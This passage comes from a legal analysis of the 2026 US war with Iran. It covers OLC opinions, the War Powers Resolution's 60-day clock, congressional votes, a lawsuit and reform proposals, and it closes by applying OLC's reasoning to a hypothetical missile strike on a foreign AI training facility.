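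A report like this states a legal basis but does not argue for it. In their letter of June 7, the senators asked Trump to publish any OLC opinion on starting the war and the OLC opinion behind his later claim that hostilities had "terminated". They assumed that the second opinion existed but left open whether the first did. Neither was public by then. The executive branch had therefore published less legal argument for the largest military operation in this series than for the 2018 missile strikes on Syria.

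Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, made the fullest legal argument on April 21. The department posted it on its website without sending it to the press. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* calls it the administration's longest explanation of its international law position, and notes that it came almost two months after the war began.

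In the text at Jewish Virtual Library, Rubinstein argued that the United States was already in an armed conflict with Iran in February and so had not started a new war. He said the conflict had lasted for years, or at least since June 2025. He cited attacks by Iran and the groups it supports, including more than 100 on US personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. He wrote that the ceasefire of June 2025 did not end the conflict, because nobody had agreed to end it and every side kept planning for more fighting. In an ongoing conflict, a state does not have to show before each operation that an attack is imminent. He therefore did not rely on imminence, though he thought the danger of nuclear weapons was relevant context.

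This argument avoids having to show that an attack was imminent, which would have been hard. Anderson points out that Israel and the United States had both described Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities as badly damaged after June 2025, and that US intelligence agencies had reportedly found no decision to resume work on a bomb. More than 100 international law experts wrote in April that there was no evidence of an imminent attack.

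But Rubinstein's statement is about the UN Charter. Even if the United States had a right under the Charter to defend itself against Iran, that would not settle whether the US Constitution required Trump or Congress to make the decision. The statement also makes the June 2025 raid look less limited. Trump may have planned a small raid, but on Rubinstein's account it was part of a conflict that later included one of the largest American air campaigns in decades.

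### Whether it was a war in the constitutional sense

Many of the war's critics can make their case without rejecting OLC's test. The 38 senators argued that the war was unconstitutional even by the standards of past administrations with a much broader view of presidential power. Anderson was more cautious, writing that the attack pushed the executive branch's "generous understandings" of that power to their limits.

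The Iran campaign comes much closer to the "prolonged and substantial military engagements" described in Caroline Krass's Libya opinion than any earlier operation that OLC defended with the test. Officials expected weeks of fighting, and possibly many American deaths, against a country that could hit US bases across the region. Two circumstances that had helped OLC approve earlier operations were also missing. Engel had concluded that escalation was unlikely in Syria, while a wider regional war was a well-known risk of attacking Iran. OLC had approved the Venezuela raid on the assurance that nobody planned a "substantial and sustained operation", as AP reported, but officials did plan one in Iran.

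Executive Functions' *The Second Most Consequential Unilateral Use of Force in American History* compared the war with earlier ones about a month after it began. It excluded wars that Congress had approved and ranked the rest by their military, economic and geopolitical effects. Only Korea clearly ranked higher. The ranking does not apply OLC's test, which has little to do with energy prices or alliances. Still, it is significant that the war's closest match is Korea rather than Libya, because OLC's own lawyers had treated Korea as the outer limit of presidential power.

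The best argument for the president relies on precedent and on the low number of American deaths. In the Venezuela opinion, T. Elliot Gaiser cited the deployments of 20,000 troops to Haiti and to Bosnia as operations that were not wars. He compared possible losses with those in Vietnam and the second Iraq war. By that standard, 18 deaths in a campaign fought mainly from the air are few, and more Americans died in each of the invasions of Grenada and Panama. OLC also treats NATO's 79-day bombing of Yugoslavia as a precedent. Gaiser rejected the idea that an operation needs Congress's approval simply because it is likely to bring down a government.

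Anderson sets out much of this argument and then criticizes it for reducing a test with several factors to a single question about the danger to American troops, regardless of what happens to the people under attack or the rest of the region. In earlier opinions, OLC had also considered whether an operation was defensive.

The argument is weak even on its own narrow terms. OLC is supposed to consider what the president expects, and this president had warned of American deaths before the toll of 18 was known. The best precedent is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but Yugoslavia did not respond by firing missiles at US bases in several countries, as Iran did. On the public facts, the Iran campaign seems more likely than not to have been a war in the constitutional sense, if that category includes anything short of a large ground invasion.

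Another defense, which would not depend on the war's size, is that Iran started it and a president may respond to an attack without asking Congress. Grunstein argues in *War against Iran* that Iran has been waging war on the United States for almost 47 years and that the 2026 campaign was self-defense within that conflict. If so, Alexander Hamilton's point that Congress need not declare a war another country has begun would apply. OLC also suggested during Trump's first term that purely defensive measures to protect Americans might not have to meet the two-part test.

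Iran has attacked Americans, sometimes fatally. But if those attacks amounted to a war that Congress no longer had to approve, any president since 1979 could have launched a full-scale attack on Iran whenever he chose. OLC did not take that view in 2020, when Engel reviewed the drone strike on Qassem Soleimani. Although the strike followed attacks on Americans, he still asked whether it was small enough not to need congressional approval.

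### The ceasefire and the first 60-day clock

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day period began with Trump's report of March 2 and ended on May 1. The administration argued that the hostilities were over. Anderson had expected it to reuse the Obama administration's argument from Libya, that a limited air campaign is not "hostilities".

Hegseth told a Senate committee on April 30 that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". The next day Trump wrote to Congress that there had been "no exchange of fire between United States Forces and Iran since April 7", according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). He concluded that the hostilities that began on February 28 "have terminated". In the same letter, he called the threat from Iran "significant", according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*.

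The US Navy began blockading Iranian ports in mid-April. On April 19 a US destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, the Toushka, and marines landed from helicopters and seized it. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* describes the incident and what followed. On May 4, US forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six military speedboats. The next day General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

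It seems unlikely that all the attacks Caine counted happened in the four days after the letter. But some may have come after May 1, and the Toushka may not have shot back, so a careful lawyer could try to defend the claim about exchanges of fire.

The blockade is a bigger problem for the administration. OLC wrote in 1962 that "a blockade is a belligerent act", and the Defense Department's law of war manual also treats it as one. In the *Prize Cases*, the Supreme Court treated Lincoln's blockade proclamation as conclusive evidence that a state of war existed. John F. Kennedy called his naval operation around Cuba a "quarantine" partly to avoid what the word "blockade" implies. According to the senators' letter, the US commander in the region, Admiral Charles Cooper, testified on May 14 that the armed conflict with Iran was continuing because of the blockade. His headquarters, Central Command,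 said on May 8 that it had more than 15,000 troops forward deployed, with over 200 aircraft and 20 warships.

The administration's strongest support is the State Department's 1975 definition of "hostilities", which requires opposing units to be exchanging fire. A real ceasefire is also a clearer break in the fighting than the handover to NATO that Harold Koh relied on in Libya. The argument would have been good if the navy had withdrawn in April, because the president would have had nothing left to end. But he kept a large force in place that stopped ships by threatening to fire on them, and it occasionally did fire. As in Libya, the War Powers Resolution made no provision for a pause.

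The senators also used Rubinstein's statement against the letter. Ten days earlier, he had argued that the June 2025 ceasefire did not end the conflict, because the parties were still planning to fight if diplomacy failed. The same was true in May 2026, when Hegseth described US forces as "locked and loaded". A government lawyer could reply, as Koh did over Libya, that "armed conflict" under international law and "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution are separate questions. That is harder to argue here because Rubinstein relied on a passage in the Pentagon's manual about when "hostilities" end.

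Officials have also said that the statute is unconstitutional. Trump suggested this earlier on May 1, though he left it out of his letter. In November, Frudd (2026) reported in *Senate Kills House-Passed Resolution To End Iran War As Tillis Flips* that the administration had argued that the law was not binding. This contradicts OLC's published opinions on the 60-day limit. The office accepted the limit in 1980, and in 1993 it wrote that "in most circumstances" the limit would not unconstitutionally restrict the president. That wording leaves room for an exception, most plausibly when troops are under attack and cannot leave safely, but applying it to a war that the United States began would be a stretch.

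### A second clock in July

The first blockade ended in late June, after the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. Statement's *Trump Claims New 60-Day Window for Military Action Against Iran* (2026) dates the memorandum to June 17. Trump then accused Iran of breaking it by attacking commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz and ordered new strikes on July 7. His report to Congress was dated July 10, a day after the 48-hour deadline. He described the strikes as "defensive" and "limited", according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026).

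Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, that the administration treated this report as opening a new 60-day period. The administration reasoned that Iran's breach of the ceasefire had created a new conflict, according to Berkemeyer in *Trump Restarts War Powers Clock With New Iran Campaign*.

Ronald Reagan's administration had done something similar in 1987 and 1988, when US and Iranian forces clashed repeatedly in the Persian Gulf. It sent Congress separate reports on individual incidents and sometimes wrote that it considered the matter closed. That let it restart the clock after each exchange of fire for at least ten months. Later, before the International Court of Justice, the United States defended its actions by citing a "recurring pattern of attacks" by Iran, although it had treated the incidents as separate in its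 reports to Congress.

Trump's lawyers have a more serious version of the same problem, because two of their claims are very hard to reconcile. In April, Rubinstein wrote that a ceasefire followed by failed talks had not ended the old conflict, so the February attack needed no new justification under international law. In July, the administration said that the ceasefire had ended the old conflict, so the new strikes started a new 60-day period. Each claim gives the president more freedom in the setting where he uses it.

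The July argument is better than the one in the May letter. A war can end, and if the enemy attacks again months later, a president should get a new 60-day clock. The two governments had signed a document, and the first blockade was over. But that blockade had lasted into late June, so the quiet period before the new strikes was only about two weeks. If a gap that short restarts the clock, a president can keep returning to war without congressional approval as long as he arranges a brief truce at least every 60 days.

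Even by the administration's count, the second 60 days ran out in early September. Full-scale US operations stopped around then. The Times of Israel's *US military says strike disabled ship trying to run blockade on Iran* (2026) reported in early November that there had been none for almost two months. But occasional strikes continued, as did a second blockade, which Trump had imposed in July.

### Two chambers vote to end the war

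The House and Senate voted 21 times on war powers measures about Iran between February 28 and November 19, 2026. Most failed. The main votes were these:

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 5 | House | Concurrent resolution requiring approval for further action | Failed, 212–219 |
| June 3 | House | Concurrent resolution ordering US forces out of hostilities | Passed, 215–208 |
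| June 23 | Senate | The concurrent resolution that the House passed on June 3 | Passed, 50–48 |
| June 24 | Senate | Kaine's joint resolution | Failed |
| July 23 | House | Representative Jayapal's resolution | Passed, 214–208 |
| July 23 | Senate | Senator Van Hollen's resolution | Failed, 47–49 |
| September 15 | House | Representative Moulton's concurrent resolution | Passed, 220–204 |
| September 24 | Senate | A House-passed concurrent resolution | Failed, 49–50 |
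| November 19 | Senate | Moulton's concurrent resolution | Failed, 48–51 |

The June vote tallies come from a court complaint quoted in RadarOnline's *Trump's 'Annihilate Iran' Threat Comes Back to Haunt Him in Explosive Lawsuit* (2026). As of June 23, both chambers had, for the first time, ordered a president to withdraw from a war on this scale. Four Republicans provided the deciding votes in the Senate: Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Rand Paul and Bill Cassidy. The next day, Trump had a tense lunch with Senate Republicans. Some of them then changed their votes, and Kaine's joint resolution failed.

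The order of the votes matters because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration statute let either chamber of Congress cancel the attorney general's decision to let someone facing deportation stay in the country. The House used this power against Jagdish Chadha, a former student. The Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights and duties without sending the president a measure to sign or veto. Both chambers had passed the concurrent resolution of June 23, but Congress did not send it to Trump. Kaine's measure would have gone to him, and would have become law if Congress had overridden his veto.

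The White House argued that the June resolution was invalid, and Trump did not withdraw. According to *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* (2026), from Representative Larson's office, Trump had a further argument after July 7, that the resolution concerned a conflict that had ended.

*Chadha* probably means that a court would not enforce the resolution as a law. The best counterargument is that in *Chadha*, Congress had given the attorney general a power and then tried to control each use of it without passing a new law. Congress never gave the president the power to start the war with Iran, so it was not taking anything back. Kaine's version was that "the president can't veto the Constitution", as quoted by Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. But this argument works only if the president needed Congress's permission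 to start the war, and under OLC's theory he did not.

Even without legal force, the resolution weakens the president's position. Anderson notes that courts consider the "expressed or implied will of Congress" when the two branches share a power, and a concurrent resolution is good evidence of that will. OLC's argument from historical practice also relies on Congress having gone along with past operations, which is hard to say of this one after both chambers voted to end it. OLC could cite the later failed votes in a future opinion, but some of those are poor evidence of support. Senator Thom Tillis voted for the measure in September and against it in November, explaining that it was "just a statement from Congress" and that he had already made that statement, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*.

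### The lawsuit and the war in December

As of September, Congress had not asked a court to enforce the June resolution, although Representative Gregory Meeks had introduced a measure in July that would have required Speaker Johnson to sue, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'*. A suit by Congress itself would have a better chance than the one individual members lost in *Campbell v. Clinton*, because after June 23 Congress could argue that it had used one of its own powers to stop the president and that he had ignored it. A judge might still find that, under *Chadha*, the resolution was not a valid way to stop him.

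On September 24, NIAC Action, the lobbying arm of the National Iranian American Council, sued Trump in federal court in Washington. It asked for a declaration that the war violates the Declare War Clause, but not for an order to stop the fighting, according to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*. It bases its standing on members whose relatives in Iran have died, been injured or lost their homes. The harm is more personal than any Captain Nathan Smith could show when he challenged the campaign against the Islamic State. But the court will have to decide whether harm to relatives abroad counts as harm to the members themselves, and whether a declaration would help remedy it.

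If the case gets past standing, its facts are unusually favorable for overcoming the political question doctrine. Under Judge Harold Greene's approach in *Dellums v. Bush*, courts would defer only in close cases, and Trump has repeatedly called the conflict with Iran a war. He also joked that he should avoid the word because "you're supposed to get approval."

By late November US forces had turned back 158 commercial ships since July and disabled six, according to *US Strikes Commercial Vessel as President Trump Singles Out Underground Iranian Complex* (Tuzara Post, 2026). A US aircraft hit the most recent, the Pacific Archer, in the stern on November 26 without injuring the crew, according to *U.S. military says it disabled another ship* (PBS News, 2026). In early November Trump confirmed a "minor" strike on an Iranian air defense system that Central Command had not announced. The Times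 of Israel counted at least two such strikes. A deadline that depends on reports to Congress is hard to apply to attacks that the military does not disclose.

Iran was also still fighting. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP* reported 17 attacks on ships in the strait between November 1 and 25 and said that talks were deadlocked. The head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council threatened to attack US-owned data centers in the Middle East if the United States struck again.

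Trump put off a decision about Iran until January, according to *The Iran Blockade Moved From Warning to Enforcement This Week* (Khalil, 2026). On December 2, *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil Exports* (Khalil, 2026) reported that Trump was not looking for a deal and that Iran was threatening Gulf oil exports unless he lifted the blockade. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January, but they will be far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Kaine said they were considering using government funding bills against the war instead.

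## Whether the opinions restrain presidents

In the cases so far, every published opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) on a president's constitutional power to attack concluded that he had it. OLC may approve whatever presidents want, or presidents may drop the plans their lawyers object to, so that nobody writes an opinion about them. The published record would look much the same either way, so judging whether the opinions restrain presidents requires looking at how OLC works and what its former members report.

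### The search for a refusal

No published OLC opinion appears to have found a planned operation unlawful for lack of congressional approval. In Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, Jack Goldsmith writes that he knows of no episode of anyone using OLC's standard for war in the constitutional sense "to deny the president the authority to use force". He led the office for nine months in 2003 and 2004, so he has presumably read opinions that the public has not. But he could have missed a refusal, and outsiders cannot check the unpublished opinions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *OLC Opinions* collects about 1,400 published opinions and others released only through lawsuits.

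Two pieces of advice come close to a refusal. In a 1980 opinion, OLC said that a president could not sustain a defense of an ally like the one in Korea without congressional approval, but nobody was planning one. In 2011, OLC told the White House that the Libya campaign amounted to "hostilities", and Obama rejected that advice. The disagreement was over a statutory deadline, not whether the Constitution allowed the attack.

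The Office of Legal Counsel's (OLC) 2002 opinion on Iraq is more revealing because it concerned a full-scale war. It concluded that George W. Bush could attack Iraq to destroy its weapons or change its government, and that "no action by Congress would be necessary". Bush did ask Congress for authorization. His father had also asked before the 1991 Gulf War, and wrote when he signed the authorization that his request did not change the executive branch's view of the president's own powers. OLC's reading of the Constitution did not require the younger Bush to ask, so his reasons were more likely political.

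### How the process favors approval

OLC's client supplies both the question and the facts. Before the Venezuela memorandum came out, Bob Bauer, Obama's White House counsel during the Libya campaign, warned in Executive Functions that the White House might ask only about law enforcement abroad, even though Trump was talking about "taking oil" and officials were describing control of the country. The memorandum was indeed about law enforcement. OLC signed it before Trump made those statements, so the office could not have considered them, but officials could have told it about any such aims.

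Ackerman (2011), in *Lost Inside the Beltway*, blames the way presidents staff OLC. Until Jimmy Carter changed the practice, only the head and one deputy were political appointees. By 2011 political appointees generally held all the leading positions, and most of the other lawyers left after two or three years. That left two or three senior career lawyers to preserve the office's traditions. Government departments that disagree about the law usually have to send OLC written arguments, while White House lawyers can telephone. When Elena Kagan worked for the White House counsel, she made long calls to Walter Dellinger at OLC to try to change his mind.

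Lawyers may properly consult by phone, but a call leaves no written argument to examine later. Ackerman's point about staffing is weaker for war powers than for other subjects, because William Rehnquist's 1970 opinion on Cambodia, written when the office was less political, also approved what the president had done.

The Office of Legal Counsel's use of precedent probably matters more than its staffing. In its 2018 Syria opinion, the office said that on war powers "we do not write on a blank slate", and called the precedents of history "still weightier" than the opinions of executive lawyers. On that view, a planned attack adds to the president's authority only if the president carries it out, and it then does so even if the legal argument for it was poor or secret.

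Mistakes are also slow to correct. According to The Intercept, more than a fifth of the opinions that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) issued from 1998 to 2013 were secret. It took OLC until January 2009, the last month of the Bush administration, to disavow its claims from 2002 and 2003 that Congress had no role in regulating the detention and interrogation of captured enemies.

Other opinions from that period stayed in place. In *Withdrawal and Release of Certain OLC Opinions*, Durbin (2025) asked the attorney general to withdraw John Yoo's 2001 opinion and the 2002 Iraq opinion because both contradict OLC's own view that a war in the constitutional sense needs congressional approval. He added that OLC did not appear to have relied on them in its other public opinions. Goldsmith noted in 2026 that the Iraq opinion was "still on the books" and that its reasoning fitted Trump's stated reasons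 for attacking Iran. As long as OLC keeps both opinions, a future president's lawyers could rely on them instead of the opinions that recognize this limit.

### Evidence that lawyers hold presidents back

Trevor Morrison, a Columbia law professor who used to work at OLC, offers the best-known defense of the office. Morrison (2011), in *Libya, “Hostilities,” the Office of Legal Counsel*, says that counting written refusals understates how much OLC constrains presidents. That seems right, since a White House that hears "no" in a meeting has little reason to ask for it in writing. In his earlier count, which Ackerman cites, 13 percent of published opinions gave the White House a fairly clear "no". Ackerman suspects that the figure would fall below 10 percent if the count included secret opinions, which typically concern national security, but he is guessing. The count also covers every subject,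 so it is weak evidence about opinions on the use of force.

Morrison's clearest example of restraint is the dispute over the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance program. Goldsmith, Deputy Attorney General James Comey and Attorney General John Ashcroft refused to certify that the program was legal. When the White House threatened to continue without their certification, nearly all of the Justice Department's leaders were prepared to resign, and the White House accepted changes. This shows that executive lawyers can stop a president from doing something he badly wants to do, but no comparable dispute over an attack abroad has become public.

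Morrison also argues that a president might accept unwelcome advice because OLC's approval helps him with Congress and the press only if people believe that OLC gives its honest view and that he normally follows it. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think OLC's proper job is to be "Keeper of the Presidential Fig Leaf", and that a president may treat it as "just another adviser" when it withholds approval. Morrison replies that if presidents did this routinely, outsiders would stop taking OLC's approval seriously. He sees the criticism a president faces for ignoring OLC as the final check.

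That check works only if the president minds the criticism. Obama faced awkward questions over Libya but continued the drone operations. Trump began the 2026 war with Iran without publishing an OLC opinion, so he apparently did not think he needed one to persuade anyone.

Lawyers may also influence a plan while it is still being developed. Johnsen (2007) argues that people who debate how well the courts and Congress check presidents have underestimated legal advisers inside the executive branch. Bauer cites Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis, who wrote a book defending John F. Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba. Chayes called the law a "moulding factor" in the policy, even though the legal position was controversial.

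Charlie Savage's book *Power Wars* provides much more detail about the Obama years. *Law Wars*, Goldsmith's review of the book, treats its 698 pages, almost all about internal debates among lawyers and security officials, as a sign of "how law-dominated war has become". Just Security's *Power Wars Symposium* likewise describes an "ascendancy" of lawyers. Long legal debates show that officials took the law seriously, but they don't show that officials attacked less often. In the 2013 debate over Syria, the lawyers urged Obama to consider asking Congress for approval but told him that he did not have to. It is also unclear whether legal advice affected the precautions in the 2018 Syria opinion, because military planners had their own reasons to keep missiles away from Russian soldiers.

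All this evidence is fairly weak because most of it comes from people with reputations to protect. Johnsen, Goldsmith and Morrison worked in OLC, Chayes was defending his own advice, and Savage relied heavily on officials. Morrison warned that leaks about the Libya decision came from people with "self-serving agendas". Memoirs have the same problem. In his, Bush defends waterboarding by saying that government lawyers had "conducted a careful legal review", which is how a president would use legal advice if its purpose were to protect him. Goldsmith describes colleagues who doubted his "fortitude for the job", a story that makes him look independent. Both accounts may be true, but Bush and Goldsmith chose what to include.

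A published test at least gives critics something specific to argue with. When OLC released the Syria opinion in 2018, Representative Adam Schiff objected that it would give presidents too much leeway, The Washington Times (2018) reported. The 38 senators who wrote to Trump about Iran could argue that the war failed even the executive branch's own test. That is a better argument to use on a president's allies than one that requires them to reject decades of practice, but so far it has not stopped an attack.

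### Four views of what the opinions are for

Goldsmith has concluded that "there are only political constraints" on a president who wants to use force. He says Congress and the public have occasionally imposed them, as in Vietnam, in Lebanon in 1983 and in Somalia in 1993, but usually only after a disaster. He holds Congress as responsible as Trump for the attack on Iran. He was more optimistic in 2012, when he thought presidents faced strong legal constraints (quoted in Renan 2020). The two views are compatible if the earlier one was mainly about detention, surveillance and interrogation, where courts and statutes have had more effect than on decisions to attack.

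Bauer's complaint is narrower. He thinks many administrations have made weak legal arguments for using force while still taking the law seriously, but he fears that OLC is becoming a "convenient vehicle" for claims that are "meritless, but politically useful". He does not blame OLC's lawyers, and he wants to know which of them the White House consulted, when, and how independent they were. His standard for legal advice is fairly permissive. In an article on national security lawyering, he doubted that lawyers can always identify a single best view of the law, and preferred reasonable readings made in good faith. That standard is realistic, but it makes convenient claims harder to tell from honest ones.

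Yoo does not consider the lack of legal restraint a defect. If the Constitution leaves the decision to attack to the president, even "preemptively", as his 2001 opinion for the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded, OLC has no reason to tell the president to wait for a vote. Congress can still refuse to fund a war, but it funds the military in advance, so a president can start one with the forces he already has. By the time he needs more money, American troops are in danger.

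Scholars such as Ruhl, who think Congress must approve offensive force, see OLC's opinions as part of the problem. Senators Tim Kaine and Todd Young (2021) take a similar view in *War, Diplomacy, and Congressional Involvement*, complaining that modern presidents have repeatedly taken offensive action without Congress's express consent. Hathaway (2021) makes an argument in *National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era* that does not depend on what the framers wanted. The rule of law requires that people bound by the law not judge their own cases, but Congress and the courts have mostly left the executive branch to judge itself on national security.

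Goldsmith's account fits the public record best on the decision whether to attack. Legal advice may still affect how large an attack is or how presidents explain it, but the evidence is too thin to say how much.

### Three reforms and how each could fail

Ackerman would give OLC's role to a tribunal of nine judges serving staggered twelve-year terms. Morrison points out that the president could still overrule the tribunal, so it would have no more authority than OLC, and no tradition behind it. Obama could have set aside the tribunal's answer in the Libya dispute too. Other reformers have concentrated on publication, the meaning of "hostilities", and funding.

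Mandatory publication would have made the largest difference to the boat strikes. In *Transparency in OLC Statutory Interpretation*, Cluchey proposed that if an OLC opinion finds that a statute does not apply to the executive branch, any program based on that opinion would be unlawful unless Congress had received it at least 30 days before the program began. If a similar rule had covered the use of force, the first boat strike would have been illegal, because OLC signed its opinion three days afterward. With full publication, outside lawyers could also have checked both the claim of an armed conflict with the cartels and the founding-era quotations that Kaine says are wrong.

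Any workable rule requiring publication would need an exception for emergencies, and presidents could call most attacks urgent. They could also redact the opinion heavily or rely on lawyers outside OLC. Even a published opinion may change very little. Daniel Maurer wrote in a Lawfare article on the Venezuela memorandum that "lack of transparency is not always the problem". The government released that memorandum in January 2026, critics found serious flaws in it, and Trump attacked Iran about six weeks later.

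A statutory definition of "hostilities" would have mattered most in Libya. If the War Powers Resolution had defined the term to include any repeated firing of weapons by US forces, including from drones, Harold Koh could not have argued that the campaign fell outside it because the crews were safe and the strikes were few. Obama would have had to stop the strikes, get Congress's approval, or claim that the 60-day limit was unconstitutional. The House was reluctant to authorize the campaign, so the strikes would probably have ended.

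The definition would not settle when the 60 days start and stop. Democracy Journal's *Rebalancing National Security* says "creative counting protocols" have made the limit easy to manipulate, and Trump's claim that the Iran hostilities had "terminated" is a recent example. A broad definition would also cover a single exchange of fire at a base, so Congress would probably write exceptions, and executive lawyers would then try to fit larger operations into them. Nor would a broad definition prevent an attack like the 2018 one on Syria, which ended long before any deadline.

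An automatic cut-off of funds would restrain presidents most, because Congress would not need to pass a new law to stop a war. Reason's *Congress Gave Away Its Authority To Declare War* (2026) reports that Trump vetoed resolutions to end US involvement in Yemen in 2019 and to limit action against Iran in 2020. With a cut-off in place in 2026, money for the Iran war would have stopped on May 1 unless Congress voted to continue it. The June votes to end the war would have been unnecessary, and Trump could not have used a veto to restore the money. Officials might also have been more cautious, since knowingly spending money that Congress has not provided can be a crime.

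The cut-off would still apply only if someone decided that hostilities were continuing, and Trump's lawyers had already said they were not. Congress would almost certainly let the military keep spending to protect its troops, and that exception could cover much of the spending on a blockade under attack. OLC could also find that a later spending law had lifted the cut-off, as it found in 2000 that Congress had approved the Kosovo campaign by funding it.

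Congress would have to enact the cut-off or the definition over a probable veto, or find a president willing to give up some of his own power. Joe Biden might have been such a president, but Democracy Journal found that his administration did little despite hints from senior officials. Katherine Thompson of the Cato Institute wants Congress to repeal the War Powers Resolution and replace it. In *The Underappreciated Legacy of the War Powers Resolution*, Anderson (2023) argues that the statute has had more effect than many people acknowledge. If he is right, repealing it before a replacement is ready would be a mistake, because Congress would lose the reports and the fast-track votes while it negotiated with a president who had no reason to hurry.

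## A missile strike on a foreign AI facility

None of the opinions discussed so far concerns a data center, so lawyers advising a president on whether he could bomb one would have to argue by analogy. The closest cases would be the 2018 strike on a chemical-weapons laboratory in Syria and the 2025 raid on Iran's nuclear sites. In each case, a president ordered a single night of attacks, without a vote in Congress, on places where another government was developing something dangerous.

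### Why a government might attack a data center

One reason for threatening AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expect that major powers may soon deter one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each could sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatened to upset the balance between them, so each would have a reason not to start such a project. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. They say they are describing this situation, not recommending attacks, and give cyberattacks as an example of what states can already do.

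*AI Sovereignty* (2026) also considers it plausible that states will physically attack clusters of data centers that train and run military AI, and compares these clusters with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. During the 2026 war, a senior Iranian official openly threatened US-owned data centers in the Middle East.

Describing attacks is closer to recommending them than it sounds, because a threat deters only if the other side believes someone will carry it out. A country that relies on this kind of deterrence therefore has to decide who may give the order. A rival may find the threat more believable if a president can act alone within hours. But a vote in Congress beforehand could also make it believable, and would show that it does not depend on one person.

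### The example

Suppose US intelligence agencies report that a large AI training site abroad is a few months from finishing a model that would greatly help the host government carry out cyberattacks and design weapons. The government has not used it to attack anyone. One night, US ships and submarines fire about 80 cruise missiles, slightly fewer than the United States fired at Syria in 2018, and destroy the site's computers and power supply. No American aircraft or soldiers enter the country, and the president has not asked Congress for approval.

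This section applies OLC's published reasoning to two hypothetical missile strikes, one on an AI facility in a country without nuclear weapons and one on an AI facility in China. It does not predict what OLC would advise or what any president would do.

### Which national interests fit

Under the first part of OLC's two-part test, the president must reasonably determine that the attack serves important national interests. The obvious interest to cite is protecting Americans. In earlier cases, such as the Islamic State's advance on Erbil, the danger to Americans was usually more immediate. In this example, Americans are in danger only if the model works as feared and the foreign government then decides to use it against them.

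OLC's October 2002 opinion on Iraq, *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law*, would help the president justify a strike. Jay Bybee, then head of the office, wrote that George W. Bush could order the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction if he concluded that their development "might endanger our national security". The danger could be that Iraq would target the United States with the weapons, or only that it would use them to destabilize the region. A lawyer could make the same argument about an AI model.

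Other accepted interests would depend on the facts:

- Helping allies would count if a threatened neighbor asked for the attack.
- Regional stability would be available in almost any case, as Bradley and Goldsmith complained in 2018.
- Support for the United Nations would count only if the Security Council had demanded something that the country refused to do, and China could veto any demand on itself.
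- Preventing a humanitarian disaster would count only if the government was using AI to harm civilians on a large scale.

The president's lawyers might also claim a new interest in stopping the development and spread of dangerous AI. OLC accepted a similar new interest in the case of chemical weapons, but it had much more support to cite than it would for AI.

| Kind of support | Chemical weapons in 2018 | Advanced AI |
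| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaties | A 1925 protocol against their use and a later convention against possessing them | No comparable treaty bans training or owning a powerful model |
| Earlier use | More than 15 Syrian attacks on one Damascus suburb since June 2017, and others elsewhere | None in the example |
| Emergency declarations | Repeated declarations since 1990 about the spread of the weapons | A 2023 order restricting US investment in Chinese technology |
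| Security Council | Several resolutions on their use in Syria | None in the example |
| Congress | Cited Iraq's chemical weapons when it authorized war in 2002 | Neither the 2001 nor the 2002 AUMF concerned AI |

The 2023 order is the nearest equivalent to the declarations that OLC cited. In it, Joe Biden declared a national emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, and restricted American investment in them. But the order concerns only China, so it does not support a strike on the other country. Deborah Pearlstein's objection that the chemical-weapons treaties did not authorize force applies even more strongly to a rule about investment.

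A bigger difference is that the United States had accepted the ban on chemical weapons for itself. American companies legally train some of the world's most powerful AI models, so a president could not say that the foreign site breaks a rule his own country follows. He would be objecting to who controls the model, which is a real national interest but close to ordinary military rivalry. If OLC accepted that interest as enough, it would have difficulty explaining why a president could not also bomb a foreign shipyard or aircraft factory.

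The purpose of the site may be unclear too. In its 2018 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) quoted the director of national intelligence, who had said that chemical and biological materials are "almost always dual-use" (they have both civilian and military uses) and move easily around the world. OLC used this to show that the weapons could spread, and a lawyer could say the same about AI chips and software. But dual use also makes it harder to tell a weapons program from a business. *AI Sovereignty* notes that a state might attack AI sites to hold back a rival's economy, including research on new materials or quantum computing. OLC says it does not judge the worth of a president's reasons, so it has little basis for asking whether he is worried about a weapon or about economic competition.

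Both versions of the strike would probably pass the first part of the test even without a new interest. The facts it requires are so easy to find that the large differences between AI and chemical weapons might not change the result.

### Acting before an attack: Cuba in 1962 and Iraq in 2002

OLC's constitutional test does not require an imminent attack, but international law usually does. Two OLC documents discuss when a country may use force earlier. Both concern weapons that an enemy had not yet used against the United States.

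The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority Under International Law to Take Action* (1962) concerned what the United States could do if the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. Norbert Schlei, then head of the office, wrote it about six weeks before the Cuban missile crisis. He did not discuss whether Congress would have to vote. In a covering note, he admitted that the memorandum had "some of the tone of a brief" and gave little space to counterarguments.

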